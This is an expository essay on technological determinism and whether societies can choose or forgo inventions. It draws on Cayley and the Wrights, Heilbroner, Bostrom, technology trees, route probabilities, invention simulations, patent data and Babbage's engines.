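# Can a society choose which technologies to invent?

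## What it would mean to choose an invention

Ordinary speech tends to merge invention, which is making a new device or method work for the first time, with adoption, which is taking up one that already exists. Historians, economists and philosophers disagree about how much say a society has over either. Technological determinism, as used here, is the claim that physical facts and incentives fix the order and content of inventions, whatever people decide. Its opponents hold that people choose among many possible technologies through money, law, custom and political power. The disagreement matters in practice because governments and campaigners try to stop particular technologies, and if the determinists are right, they can only delay them.

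The dispute centres on prerequisites, which are whatever must exist before anyone can make a given technology, including earlier components, knowledge, supplies, buyers and permission. The aeroplane's prerequisites took a long time to appear. In September 1809 an English baronet, George Cayley, sent a scientific journal the principles of winged flight. He wrote in *On Aerial Navigation* that the whole problem was to make a surface carry a load by driving it against the resistance of the air. He had measured that resistance by whirling a plate one foot square on the end of an arm, and he had weighed birds and measured their wings. He calculated that a cloth sail of about 200 square feet, moving at 35 feet per second, would hold up a man and machine weighing 200 pounds if pulled forward with a force of about 21 pounds. That is roughly 1.3 horsepower, leaving aside the drag of the rest of the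 craft.

Cayley lacked a "first mover", an engine that gave more power for its weight than muscle. The Boulton and Watt steam engine was too heavy. He sketched a lighter one, with thin tubes in place of the big boiler, and estimated that it would weigh 90 to 100 pounds for one horsepower, not counting fuel and water. He also knew of an engine that burned oil of tar, which had failed because it cost about eight times as much to run as a steam engine of the same force. He thought that only the work of skilled craftsmen was missing, but flight took another 94 years. Hobbs, in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design*, dates the first powered and controlled flight to December 1903. *1903 Engine* lists the Wrights' motor at 12 horsepower and 180 pounds, roughly a sixth of the weight per horsepower that Cayley had hoped for. Its case was made of aluminium, which nobody had yet isolated in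 1809, and *Wright Engines & Props* credits a then recent advance in hardening the metal.

Nobody refused the aeroplane during the 94 years between Cayley and the Wrights. A society that cannot build a machine has not chosen against it, so the gap is not evidence that societies can decline inventions.

### Four distinctions

Declining to adopt a device is easier than preventing its invention. *Do Machines Make History?* (Heilbroner, 1967) mentions the small steam engine of Hero of Alexandria, which existed in antiquity long before anyone used steam to power a mill. The paper's example of interchangeable parts is closer to a choice. The system appeared first in France and then independently in England, but it took hold in neither country for lack of government interest or a market. It succeeded in the United States, where the government backed it, labour was expensive and there were no guild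 traditions to obstruct it. France and England went without a working method, but only after it had been invented there.

Delaying a technology is also different from forgoing it, which means not developing something that is within reach. When a country lacks a technology this year, nobody can tell from this year's evidence whether it has given the technology up for good or is only late. The claim that refusal "only delays" therefore can't be proven wrong unless it includes a date by which the technology will be developed. Delay can still be worthwhile. A forty-year postponement lasts a whole working life, and laws, skills and defences can change a good deal in that time.

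Refusing a technology is also far harder for the whole world than for a small community. A religious community can do without cars while its neighbours drive, but the world goes without a technology only if every group able to develop it abstains. Evidence that small communities can refuse technologies therefore does not show that the world can.

Finally, a broad capability such as flight is different from a particular design such as the biplane. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, Cayley's 1799 design had fixed wings, a movable tail, and rows of flappers under the wings for thrust. He later also worked with the idea of a braced biplane, according to Monash University's *Sir George Cayley Bt.* A footnote in Heilbroner's article quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 basically different means of flying. Most capabilities likewise have several routes, where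 a route is a set of prerequisites sufficient to reach a given technology. People may well have chosen the biplane over its rivals, but it does not follow that they could have chosen not to develop flight at all.

### The determinist argument

The argument that refusal is futile can be set out in four steps:

1. Every invention needs earlier ones, so inventions can arrive only in certain orders.
2. Once the earlier inventions exist, several people will find the new one independently, so one person's restraint does not prevent it.
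3. Those who use the new technology gain an advantage that those who refuse it cannot match.
4. Therefore refusing a technology only delays it.

Premise 1 sets only an earliest date for an invention. Lenses make a telescope possible, but nobody has to build one. Premise 2 adds that a possible invention will come soon, and premise 3 extends the argument from invention to adoption, provided that people who use a technology compete with those who refuse it. Even if all three are true, the conclusion also depends on the assumption that whoever wants the prerequisites can get them. If a single supplier can withhold an essential part, ten would-be inventors may all fail.

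Heilbroner gave the first premise its best-known modern defence, and Smith (1994) reprinted his article in *Does Technology Drive History?* as the one that had renewed the debate among historians of technology. Heilbroner started from Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. He split this into two questions, whether technology follows a fixed sequence and whether it then shapes the social order. Both ideas are called determinism, but only the first bears on whether anyone can choose an invention. Heilbroner argued that technology does follow a fixed sequence. In his view, the steam-mill follows the hand-mill because it is the next stage on "one and only one grand avenue of advance", and hydroelectric power could not come before steam, nor nuclear power before electricity.

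He offered three pieces of evidence. First, different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, known as simultaneous invention, which suggests a shared frontier of knowledge. Second, technology makes no great leaps; nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to get power from the atom in 1700. Third, technical progress seems predictable, since many scientists would be willing to say in general terms what technology will be able to do in 25 or even 50 years.

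These arguments vary in strength, and Heilbroner claimed only that they made his view plausible enough to investigate; he knew of no empirical studies. The absence of leaps supports only premise 1, because it doesn't show that an invention within reach must be made. The point about prediction rests on what he expected scientists to be willing to say, and he acknowledged that some past forecasts had been ludicrous. He cited Gilfillan's 21 means of flying as evidence of order, reasoning that inventions without a common cause would not arrive in groups serving one function. But the same list fits poorly with the idea of a single avenue of advance, because it shows how many different machines can serve one purpose.

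Heilbroner's argument that knowledge and material competence limit what any society can make is more durable. Technical practice may lag behind what people know but can hardly run ahead of it. Material competence matters too, since a steam engine requires large iron cylinders cast with tolerable accuracy as well as some understanding of steam. Hero's machine was an expensive toy, but Watt and Boulton wanted one that produced power economically, and they had great trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder. One good workshop is not enough, because many other industries have to alter their products to fit the new machine, and that depends on specialised firms and on capital that builds up slowly. These limits explain why a society cannot skip ahead in its technical development, but they have much less to do with whether it can stop.

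Heilbroner conceded that the direction of technology is partly the result of policy, because whether it advances in war, farming or industry depends partly on the rewards that a society offers. He also thought determinism "peculiarly a problem of a certain historic epoch", one in which technical change had broken loose while the means of controlling it were still rudimentary. On this reading, the lack of control came from the institutions of 1967, which could change.

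The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, argued that technology can develop along different paths and still reach the same capabilities. His *The Future of Humanity* (2009) proposes the Technological Completion Conjecture: unless research and development effectively end, people will sooner or later gain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". The conjecture makes no prediction for a world where research stops, and it does not specify which designs will provide the capabilities. In his view, funding may speed up one capability and delay another, but the neglected one eventually arrives, either by an indirect route or because general progress has made the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. The aeroplane fits this pattern fairly well, since the Wrights could use engines and metals that Cayley did not have.

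Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop the only technology that gives a capability but never do so, even as other research continues. This second possibility would mean forgoing a technology worldwide and permanently. The conjecture implies that this won't happen, but Bostrom offers little proof. The conjecture also sets no date, so a delay of several centuries would be consistent with it. Bostrom adds that people may never use some of the capabilities they obtain.

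Bostrom gives a reason for premise 3 in a shorter encyclopedia entry with the same title. When one country adopted policies that stopped growth, he writes, others kept developing and eventually gained enough advantage to invade it or force it to reform. He adds that this would not hold if the world ever came under a single highest authority, because there would be no outside competitor to punish a refusal. Premise 3 thus depends on political arrangements that could change.

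The boldest recent version comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that humanity is more like a stream running down into a valley than a captain steering a ship. Barriers can slow the water without changing where it ends up. The essay predicts that people will arrive at "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", and by much the same means, whatever anyone now decides. This goes well beyond Bostrom, who made no claim about order or means. The founders have a commercial interest in the conclusion, and the essay closes by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. This is a reason to check the argument closely, though it does not refute it.

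They rest it on a technology tree, a diagram in which each technology is linked to the earlier ones it needs, and they hold that people discover this tree rather than design it. Their evidence is simultaneous invention and the similarities between societies that had no contact. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met a civilisation that had been separated from his own for over 10,000 years but also had irrigated farming, gridded cities, a concept of zero, money, a monarch and a bureaucracy. These similarities suggest that some problems have few good solutions. But Cortés had crossed the ocean to get there, and the two societies had not reached the same technologies at the same time, so the comparison is compatible with very long delays in invention.

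Barnett and his co-authors also answer two counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They argue that coal, gas and hydroelectric dams can stand in for nuclear power, and that cloning would take decades or longer to give anyone an edge. They say the proper test is a technology with unique and immediate benefits, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to limit their spread. These replies narrow the essay's thesis from the whole future course of civilisation to technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". For everything else, they in effect allow that societies may have a choice. They then place artificial intelligence among the technologies that offer such advantages, arguing that machines could in principle do any human task and that a country without them would quickly fall behind.

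In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller accepts much of the determinists' argument but rejects the moral they draw from it. Just as some water stays in lakes and glaciers for a very long time before reaching the sea, the Amish still exist despite every modern incentive. Keller's main point is that even a fixed end can be reached in very different ways. The United States, Canada, Australia and India were all bound to leave British rule, but power passed slowly and peacefully in Canada and Australia, while India's independence displaced millions. If the route can differ that much, slowing down or preparing is worth something even to a determinist.

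### The argument for social choice

Few historians and sociologists who study technology hold the determinist view. Ideas of inevitability "are now considered laughable" in those fields, according to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*. Close study of how a technology develops reveals social, cultural and political choices where outsiders see laws. The political theorist Langdon Winner wrote that the newer theories stress "numerous branching points, and continuing negotiation among social groups". IEEE Technology and Society Magazine's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes him to show how far scholars' views have moved from the public's. Its chief example of the popular view is Senator Bernie Sanders, who describes AI as something that is simply going to transform the world, even though he wants a 32-hour week and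 higher taxes on the rich in response to it.

The standard example is the bicycle, which the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied in 1984. Athletic young men prized the high-wheeled bicycle for its speed and daring, but women and older riders considered it dangerous. Makers tried many arrangements of wheels, frames and tyres for years before the low "safety" bicycle won. Engineering alone could not have determined the winner, because the groups wanted different things from a bicycle.

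Even the mill in Marx's slogan has a history of this sort. MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, cites work by the historian Marc Bloch suggesting that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because a central watermill made it easier to extract dues from peasants. If Bloch was right, both mills were available at the same time, and lords backed the one that served their power.

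In a paper for UNESCO, summarised in the University of Sussex's *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece* (2026), Adrian Smith and Andy Stirling argue that power over social choices in technology shapes the future, and that this power is concentrated among interests that find it convenient for technological change to look predetermined. They want more public participation in those choices and support for a wider range of technological pathways. In effect, they are calling for steering, which means using money, prices or rules to change which technologies people develop first or most.

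How much this bears on the determinist argument depends on the distinction between capabilities and designs. The bicycle study is good evidence that social groups select among designs. It does not show that a society with steel tubing, rubber and good roads could have gone without bicycles altogether, so Bostrom could accept all of it. But it does count against the stronger claim in the Mechanize essay that technologies come in roughly the same way whatever people choose. Early and sometimes accidental choices can also affect which technologies later prevail. This effect, called path dependence, may leave a society with one design long after the reasons for preferring it have gone.

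The other argument for choice accepts premise 1 and builds on it. If a technology cannot exist without certain prerequisites, then whoever controls a scarce one can withhold it. A chokepoint is a prerequisite with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can block the technologies that depend on it. Governments have long thought this way. Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in August 1939, which warned that uranium might make a new kind of bomb possible, also reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. The Americans built the bomb anyway, with uranium from elsewhere. A chokepoint holds only if there is no other supply and no way around the prerequisite, and if those who control it keep agreeing to withhold it. Withholding it usually also prevents or slows useful technologies that need the same prerequisite.

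Barnett and his co-authors list three earlier restrictions that failed, but none tests whether a society can control a prerequisite that is bulky, expensive and made in only a few places. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers carried the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, and the software spread over the internet. Both restrictions failed to contain information, which is easy to copy. In the third case, Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press to control what people printed rather than to do without printing.

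### Why the two sides read the same history differently

No amount of historical evidence will settle all of this disagreement. In *Making AI Inevitable*, political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) reach the same conclusion about a related dispute, between "transformationalists", who expect artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks) to remake society, and "skeptics", who do not. They trace that dispute to beliefs about how history unfolds, which also shape views on whether a society can choose its inventions. The two disputes are still distinct, because a person could expect AI to have enormous effects and still think its form a matter of choice.

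The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis disagree about how the growth of complexity will continue. Much of Kurzweil's data came from Modis's own research, but Kurzweil sees an exponential curve in it, while Modis sees the middle of an S-curve that will flatten. Data from the middle of the curve cannot show who is right. Modis's model has had failures too. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent of people, but the American figure has since passed 90 per cent.

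The length of history people examine matters as much as the curve they draw through it. Bostrom compares the future to a traveller whose position can't be predicted after one hour, but who will surely have arrived after five. Over two centuries, flight looks inevitable. A historian who follows one workshop for ten years sees arguments over money, materials and shape, any of which might have gone another way. Both views can be right about the period they cover, and the disagreement starts when people apply the conclusion from one timescale to the other.

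Belief can also change the outcome. Fisher and Severini argue that if general AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was and raced to be first. Premise 3 would then depend partly on people accepting it. That would not make it false, because the competitors would still be racing even if they had started from a mistaken belief, and a country that gave up the belief would not make its rivals give it up.

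The next two sections cover premise 1, explaining how inventions depend on earlier ones and what an economy must supply. Later discussions cover premise 2, by asking whether someone else will invent a thing anyway, and premise 3, by looking at communities that select their own technology and at technologies that states and scientists have held back. The conclusion that refusal only delays invention also depends on whether a society can limit some research and stay free to innovate, how far money, prices and rules redirect invention, and whether anyone can control a scarce prerequisite for long. The computing behind advanced AI is the current test of such control.

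## How inventions depend on earlier inventions

W. Brian Arthur's *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, an excerpt from a 2009 book, defends in detail Premise 1 of the determinist argument, that every invention needs earlier ones. Arthur, an economist at the Santa Fe Institute, holds that people always make new technologies by combining existing ones. His main example is the triode. In the early 1900s Lee de Forest added a third electrode to a vacuum tube, hoping to amplify faint radio signals, but it did not work. In 1911 and 1912 several engineers, including de Forest, combined the triode with other standard circuit parts to make a working amplifier. A slightly different combination produced an oscillator, which generates radio waves of a single frequency, and with a few more parts engineers had modern transmitters and receivers. Engineers also used triodes as switches in logic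 circuits, from which they built early computers.

Arthur argues that even penicillin depended on earlier technologies. Fleming noticed what a mould did without combining anything, but a usable drug also required processes to isolate the active substance, purify it, produce it in quantity and deliver it. Arthur counts manufacturing methods among the technologies an invention depends on, and he concedes that deciding which of these matter most is partly a question of taste. His definition is so broad that the claim that inventions depend on earlier ones is close to a truism, since nobody can make anything without some existing method. The claim becomes informative only when someone names the specific methods and parts that a particular invention needed.

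Every technology ultimately relies on natural effects. Oil refining, an example from the Santa Fe Institute's *The Nature of Technology*, relies on the fact that different components of vaporised crude oil condense at different temperatures. In *Does Technology Evolve?*, Arthur (2009) treats newly discovered effects as a source of building blocks alongside the combination of existing technologies, so the stock of parts can grow through science as well as tinkering.

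Arthur writes that if technologies had by chance appeared in a different order, people would have built different technologies from them. He therefore rejects Heilbroner's view that technology can advance along only one path, even though he accepts premise 1.

### Needing all of the parts, or any one of them

Mathematicians would call a technology tree a directed acyclic graph, because no chain of its links leads back to its starting point. The name "tree" is loose, because an invention often joins several lines of technology and the branches of a real tree do not rejoin.

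A link between two inventions can mean that the later one requires the earlier one, or that the earlier one is one of several options. An amplifier needs a triode and the other parts of its circuit, so it can't be built if any of them is missing. A mill needs only one of a water wheel, a windmill or a steam engine. If a diagram uses the same arrow for both cases, readers can't tell whether withholding a component would block the technology or only change its design.

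Suppose that people can reach a target by combining A with B, or by combining C with D, and that each component becomes available within a given period with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Each route is then open with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. People miss the target only if both routes are closed, so they reach it with probability 1 − (1 − 0.81)² ≈ 0.96. The table shows how this result changes when a government cuts the probability of one or more components to 0.1, and when both routes also need a fifth component, E.

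| Situation | Probability of reaching the target |
|---|---|
| Two routes, every component at 0.9 | 0.96 |
| A cut to 0.1 | 0.83 |
| A and C both cut to 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Both routes also need E, every component at 0.9 | 0.87 |
| E alone cut to 0.1 | 0.10 |

An almost complete ban on A achieves little, because inventors can use a route that doesn't need A. To stop the target, a government must either block something in every route, as with A and C, or block a component that all the routes share, such as E. If E's probability is 0.1, the target's probability cannot rise above 0.1, even if inventors find ten more routes that need E.

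Such a ban would also prevent or delay useful technologies that share a prerequisite with the restricted one. If forty other products contain E, a ban on E affects all forty. The further back in the graph a government looks, the more easily it will find a prerequisite that every route shares, but the more other technologies will depend on it. According to Arthur, jet engines need machine tools to make their compressors and turbines precisely enough. A ban on machine tools would stop the production of jet engines, along with most other things made of metal.

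The example overstates the ban's effect by assuming fixed probabilities, because people who lose A will put more effort into C and D. If that effort raises C and D to 0.95 each, the target's probability climbs from 0.83 back to 0.91. The example also assumes that the probabilities are independent, which overstates the inventors' chances when routes share a component. If B and D come from the same factory, for instance, a fire there closes both routes.

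### How many routes a goal has

The essayist Gwern, in *Technology Forecasting*, argues that most technological goals can be reached by many routes, and criticises people who find one weak step in a proposed technology and conclude that it will never work. A technology fails only if every route to it fails. A critic of the Montgolfier brothers' balloons or the Wrights' aeroplane could have said, correctly, that their methods would never reproduce the flight of a bird. The critic would have been wrong to infer that people could not fly, since any of Gilfillan's 21 means of flying would do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, pursued several methods of obtaining bomb material in parallel. Each method faced formidable obstacles, but the project needed only one to work.

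Gwern objects to estimates that multiply a string of small chances, because most of the steps have alternatives. A critic of cryonics, the preservation of dead people at low temperature in the hope of reviving them, might give each of four steps a 10 per cent chance and arrive at one in 10,000. Gwern's correction is fair, but every step must still succeed. If each step had three independent alternatives, each with a 10 per cent chance, the chance of completing one step would rise to 27 per cent, and the chance of completing all four to about half of one per cent. That is over fifty times the critic's figure, but still small.

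Gwern allows two exceptions. Physical law may make a goal impossible, however many routes are tried. Or a technology may require one step that is very hard in every known form. Gwern's example is iterated embryo selection, a proposal to select for chosen human traits over many laboratory generations by turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again. There is probably only one effective procedure for those conversions, so the scheme fails if nobody masters it. Genome synthesis, which would assemble a human genome from its chemical units to a chosen design, has several competing methods. Gwern therefore bets on synthesis, although embryo selection had a considerable head start.

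The bet also shows how narrow the exception is. Embryo selection requires stem-cell conversion, but someone who wants a genome optimised for particular traits could synthesise one instead. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that banning the conversions would prevent such genomes. The opposite mistake is to count methods as separate routes without checking whether they share a starting point. The Manhattan Project's methods of producing bomb fuel differed greatly, but all of them started from uranium, including the reactors, which made plutonium from it.

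Gwern's historical cases are mostly successes picked with hindsight, so they are weak evidence about how often all the routes to a goal fail. Trying several routes at once also costs money. The Manhattan Project could do it because its budget was nearly unlimited, but another goal may have five possible routes and funding for only one.

### A tree drawn from the historical record

Étienne Fortier-Dubois, a writer in Montreal, has drawn a technology tree of real inventions and explained in *Asterisk* how he did it. When he wrote, the tree held over 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis, and more than 1,700 links between them. He took the idea from *Civilization*, a 1980 board game made famous by Sid Meier's 1991 video game, in which each discovery unlocks new units and buildings. Critics have long complained about such games. The Game Studies article *Technology Trees*, which compares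 four historical strategy games, identifies at least three forms of technological determinism in the structure of their trees, but notes that designers have great freedom in portraying individual technologies. Fortier-Dubois accepts the complaint but attributes the problem mostly to the need to make a game playable, a constraint historians don't face.

He compiled the tree by hand, mainly from Wikipedia, and consulted scholarly books and articles when a claim looked doubtful. He defines a technology as knowledge that people create on purpose for a practical end and embody in something physical. This excludes art, philosophical ideas, political events and business models. As a rule of thumb, he includes an invention if it has its own Wikipedia page and provides a new capability. He dates each invention by its first practical version, which can be hard to identify. The light-emitting diode,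 for example, could be dated to 1927, 1962 or 1968. When several people invented the same thing independently, he usually includes only the first instance.

The tree helps show how long after its parts exist an invention can appear. Craftsmen in the Middle East were blowing glass about 2,000 years ago, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. Fortier-Dubois has to date old inventions by surviving evidence, so hourglasses may have existed earlier. Even so, a gap of about 1,300 years fits the view that prerequisites limit how early an invention can appear without determining when it does.

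The tech tree is much less useful for deciding what a ban would have prevented, because its connections include improvements and inspirations as well as prerequisites, according to the project description reproduced in beSpacific's *Historical tech tree*. One chain in the tree runs from the Colt revolver to the film camera. The astronomer Pierre Janssen borrowed the revolving mechanism in 1874 to photograph Venus crossing the sun, Étienne-Jules Marey adapted Janssen's device, and Marey's work probably influenced Thomas Edison. This chain does not show that cinema required the revolver. There is a much stronger case that weather forecasting required the telegraph, because forecasters needed reports that travelled faster than the weather.

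Fortier-Dubois's tree cannot be a full list of prerequisites, because it has only about 1.1 links per technology, and Arthur names four or five prerequisites for penicillin alone. It also records only the routes people took, so it cannot show whether a blocked inventor would have found a substitute. Months into the work, Fortier-Dubois was still noticing that things as basic as the compass and the semiconductor were missing, and he says that nobody can extrapolate from the tree to the next big technology.

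### Running invention again on a computer

Researchers can study how inventions depend on earlier ones by removing a step from a simulation and starting it again. They can't do this with real history, for example by taking radio out of the early twentieth century to see whether radar still appears.

*The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) simulated this process with logic circuits. The program began with a single component, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. At each step it wired together between 2 and 12 existing circuits at random and compared the result with a list of useful functions, such as comparing or adding binary numbers. If a new circuit came closer to performing one of these functions than any earlier circuit, or did the same job with fewer components, the program kept it as a single part that later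 circuits could use.

Within 250,000 steps, the program had produced circuits including one that adds two 4-bit (four-digit binary) numbers. Arthur and Polak then cut the list of needs to those they thought useful for addition, and an 8-bit adder appeared within 64,000 steps. With the general list, some runs took over 675,000 steps to reach even a 4-bit adder. An 8-bit adder is one of more than 10^177,554 possible functions with the same number of inputs and outputs, so random wiring alone had no realistic chance of finding it. The program found one because it had kept simpler circuits it had found earlier.

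Arthur and Polak removed the full adder, a small circuit that adds two digits and a carried digit, from the shortened list of needs. The program then failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. It could still have wired together a full adder by chance, but nothing on the list would have led it to keep the circuit. In *An Experiment in Evolution*, Arthur suggests that radar, similarly, might not have developed without radio and the need for radio communication. If he is right, a society could miss a technology because it never wanted the things that lead to it. But a society that deliberately avoided radar this way would also have to do without radio.

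The order of invention varied from run to run. Negation is a simpler function than implication ("if this, then that"), but in some runs implication came first and was used in many later circuits until parts with fewer components displaced it. Arthur compares this with people making their tools from bronze or iron, depending on which metal came first. The same simple circuits emerged in different runs, but no run produced all of the complex ones. These results are closer to Bostrom's view than to the Mechanize founders' prediction of a nearly fixed order.

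An earlier paper, *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003), tested more systematically whether any one stepping stone is essential. It used Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for processing time. Each population began with 3,600 identical programs that could reproduce but not perform any logic. A program earned extra processing time by performing any of nine logic functions. The easiest functions doubled its processing time, while the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU marks where two strings of bits match and takes at least five NAND operations.

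When Lenski and colleagues rewarded all nine functions, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When they rewarded only EQU, none of 50 did, even though those populations tried more variants on average (about 21.5 million, compared with 12.2 million). They then removed the rewards for one or two of the eight simpler functions at a time, testing all 36 possible combinations with ten populations each. EQU evolved at least once in every combination and in 124 of the 360 populations overall, or 34 per cent, compared with 46 per cent under full rewards. The populations therefore needed rewards for some of the simpler functions, but not for any particular one or two.

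This seems to conflict with the full adder, whose removal stopped everything after it. The results probably differ because of how many alternatives remained. Arthur and Polak had already cut their list to 13 needs, eight of which were adders of increasing size, so little else could lead to a 2-bit adder. In the 36 settings where Lenski and colleagues withdrew only one or two rewards, at least six of the eight simpler functions were still rewarded. Both results fit the arithmetic of routes, in which losing one component matters much more when few routes remain than when many do. We cannot tell from these experiments which case a real technology resembles.

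The comparison with history is weak in several other ways, which do not all bias the results in the same direction. Arthur and Polak acknowledge that inventors seldom combine parts at random and that nobody publishes a list of society's needs. The most important difference is foresight. Selection in Avida cannot preserve a useless function for its later value, but a government can pay for a factory whose product has no use until the next stage of a project succeeds. The simulations therefore probably exaggerate how much a lack of demand for one invention blocks the later ones that depend on it.

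The simulations also make parts easier to obtain and replace than they are in reality. Logic gates in a computer are free, a better part replaces the old one everywhere at once, and no supplier can refuse to sell. Arthur and Polak's targets also suited their method, because large adders repeat the pattern of small ones. Their program did worse when they used random functions as the intermediate needs. The simulations also leave out the discovery of new natural effects, such as X-rays, because everything in them follows from the NAND gate. Avida is further limited as a model of invention because it imitates biological evolution. In lecture slides, Arthur (2016) argues that biology accumulates small changes gradually, whereas new technologies arise from abrupt combinations, and that most of technology's Darwinian evolution happens after a device already exists.

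### What patents and recipes reveal about components

*Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) analyses US patents from 1790 to 2010, using the codes examiners use to label the technologies responsible for each invention's novelty. There are about 161,000 codes, and 77 per cent of the patents carry at least two. The share with only one has fallen from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12 per cent. Roughly 60 per cent of new patents introduced a combination of codes that no earlier patent had used, while the other 40 per cent refined an existing combination. This ratio barely changed in almost two centuries. New codes, however, became much rarer after about 1870, and since then inventors have worked mostly by recombining known functions.

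If most new devices recombine functions that are already widespread, it is harder to block inventions by restricting their parts, because few will depend on something new that a government can still keep scarce. But a patent code stands for a function, such as a way of measuring electrical properties, and doesn't show whether the materials or machines needed to perform it are easy to get.

The codes have other defects as evidence. They cover only what is new in a patent, not everything it uses, so the 77 per cent figure probably understates how common combination is. When examiners create a code, they also apply it to old patents. This can give a recently recognised function an early date, which may explain part of the apparent slowdown after 1870. The codes also exclude inventions that nobody patented.

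Youn and colleagues also calculated how many combinations the codes would allow, and inventors have used only a tiny fraction of them. The number of unused combinations overstates society's freedom to choose, because many would be useless, such as the paper's example of a toothbrush that makes espresso. Path dependence and the settled habits of professions and markets may explain why some of the others remain unused, but Youn and colleagues leave open how many.

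A component's collateral cost also changes over time, because people find more uses for it as they acquire other components to combine it with. Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2016) measured this effect in *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, using data on 79,258 English words made from 26 letters, 56,498 recipes made from 381 ingredients, and 1,158 software products made with 993 development tools. They define a component's usefulness as the number of products people can make with it but not without it.

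A product can be made only when all its components are available, just as a cook can make a recipe only with every ingredient in the kitchen. When the number of ingredients in the kitchen grows from n to n′, the number of possible recipes with s ingredients that include a given one grows on average by a factor of about (n′/n)^(s−1). Doubling the number of ingredients therefore multiplies the two-ingredient recipes containing cocoa, for example, by about 2, and the ten-ingredient recipes containing it by about 512. As a result, a component used mainly in complex products is useful in few products at first and in many more as other components become available.

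Cocoa and cayenne illustrate the crossover. In the full kitchen of 381 ingredients, cayenne appears in 7,950 recipes and cocoa in 4,801. But cayenne recipes use more ingredients, an average of 10.6 against 7.2 for cocoa. With only a third of the ingredients, a cook could still make roughly 40 of the cayenne recipes (about 0.5 per cent) and 85 of the cocoa recipes (1.8 per cent). A cook with the small kitchen who had to give up one of the two would do better to give up cayenne, but that choice would rule out more recipes once the kitchen was full. Such reversals are rare among letters, moderately common among ingredients and very common among software tools.

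A government that counts only a component's present uses will therefore tend to underestimate what would be lost by banning it, especially if the component goes mainly into complicated products. Fink and colleagues show how to improve the estimate by projecting a component's future usefulness from the complexity of the products that people can already make. Their method assumes that every possible product and its components are already listed, and that only which components people have changes. That works for testing a forecast against known products. No such list exists for technologies that nobody has thought of yet, so a government can only guess from today's products how useful a component will be in them.

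Inventors also save effort by treating a group of parts as one module. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (2019) explains this with children playing with Lego bricks. A child who glues wheels to axles can build more toys from the same number of randomly chosen pieces, because those parts usually go together. A child who also glues together pieces that only occasionally belong in the same toy ends up worse off. Useful modules also change which suppliers a company depends on. A carmaker that buys complete engines no longer has to obtain hundreds of separate parts, but it depends on the engine supplier. If only one firm can assemble a module, as is nearly true of some advanced computer chips, that module can be a chokepoint even when most of its materials are common.

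## What an economy must supply before a device can be made

Even with a correct design, somebody must obtain the materials, find machine tools that can shape them accurately enough, hire people who know the work, buy parts from specialists, and find buyers who will pay enough to cover the cost. Heilbroner was describing this kind of limit when he remarked on the large iron cylinders that steam engines required.

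Ede argues in *Technology and Society* that the ancient Egyptians could have built a light bulb, since it is only glass, a little metal and some ceramics. That seems doubtful, because a filament soon burns out unless a good pump has removed the air around it. His main point is sounder, that a bulb is useless without a generating plant, wires, and people to maintain them. A cheap bulb also depends on mines, refineries, factories and shops. A missing prerequisite of this sort need not stop an inventor who has enough money. Thomas Edison's companies built power stations and laid cables so that customers could use his lamps.

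### Babbage's unfinished engines

The English mathematician Charles Babbage had a design, a skilled engineer and government money, but he did not finish his machine. He wanted it to remove the errors from the printed tables that navigators, bankers and engineers relied on. In 1834, a writer checked 40 volumes of such tables and counted 3,700 acknowledged errors, and some of the corrections were wrong.

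Babbage's "difference engine" would calculate tables using only addition. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16, for example, differ by 3, 5 and 7, and each difference is 2 more than the last. Adding 2 to 7 gives 9, and adding 9 to 16 gives the next square, 25. A machine that repeats such additions can tabulate any polynomial (a sum of whole-number powers of x, each multiplied by a constant) without multiplying.

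After building a small model in 1822, Babbage spent a decade on the full-size Difference Engine No. 1, which needed about 25,000 parts. The toolmaker Joseph Clement made parts for it until 1833, when, according to the Computer History Museum's *A Brief History*, he stopped work and dismissed his men after a dispute over compensation for moving his workshop. He had completed about 12,000 parts, most of which were later scrapped. A section of about 2,000 parts that he had assembled in 1832 still works.

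The government spent £17,470 on Babbage's engine and received less than half of it. Swade's *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer* compares this with the £784 price of the steam locomotive *John Bull*, built in 1831. The same money would have bought 22 of them. The government withdrew in 1842, partly on the advice of the Astronomer Royal, George Airy, who called the machine "worthless". Babbage had no other buyer, because accurate tables would have helped many people a little, but none of them enough to justify paying for an engine.

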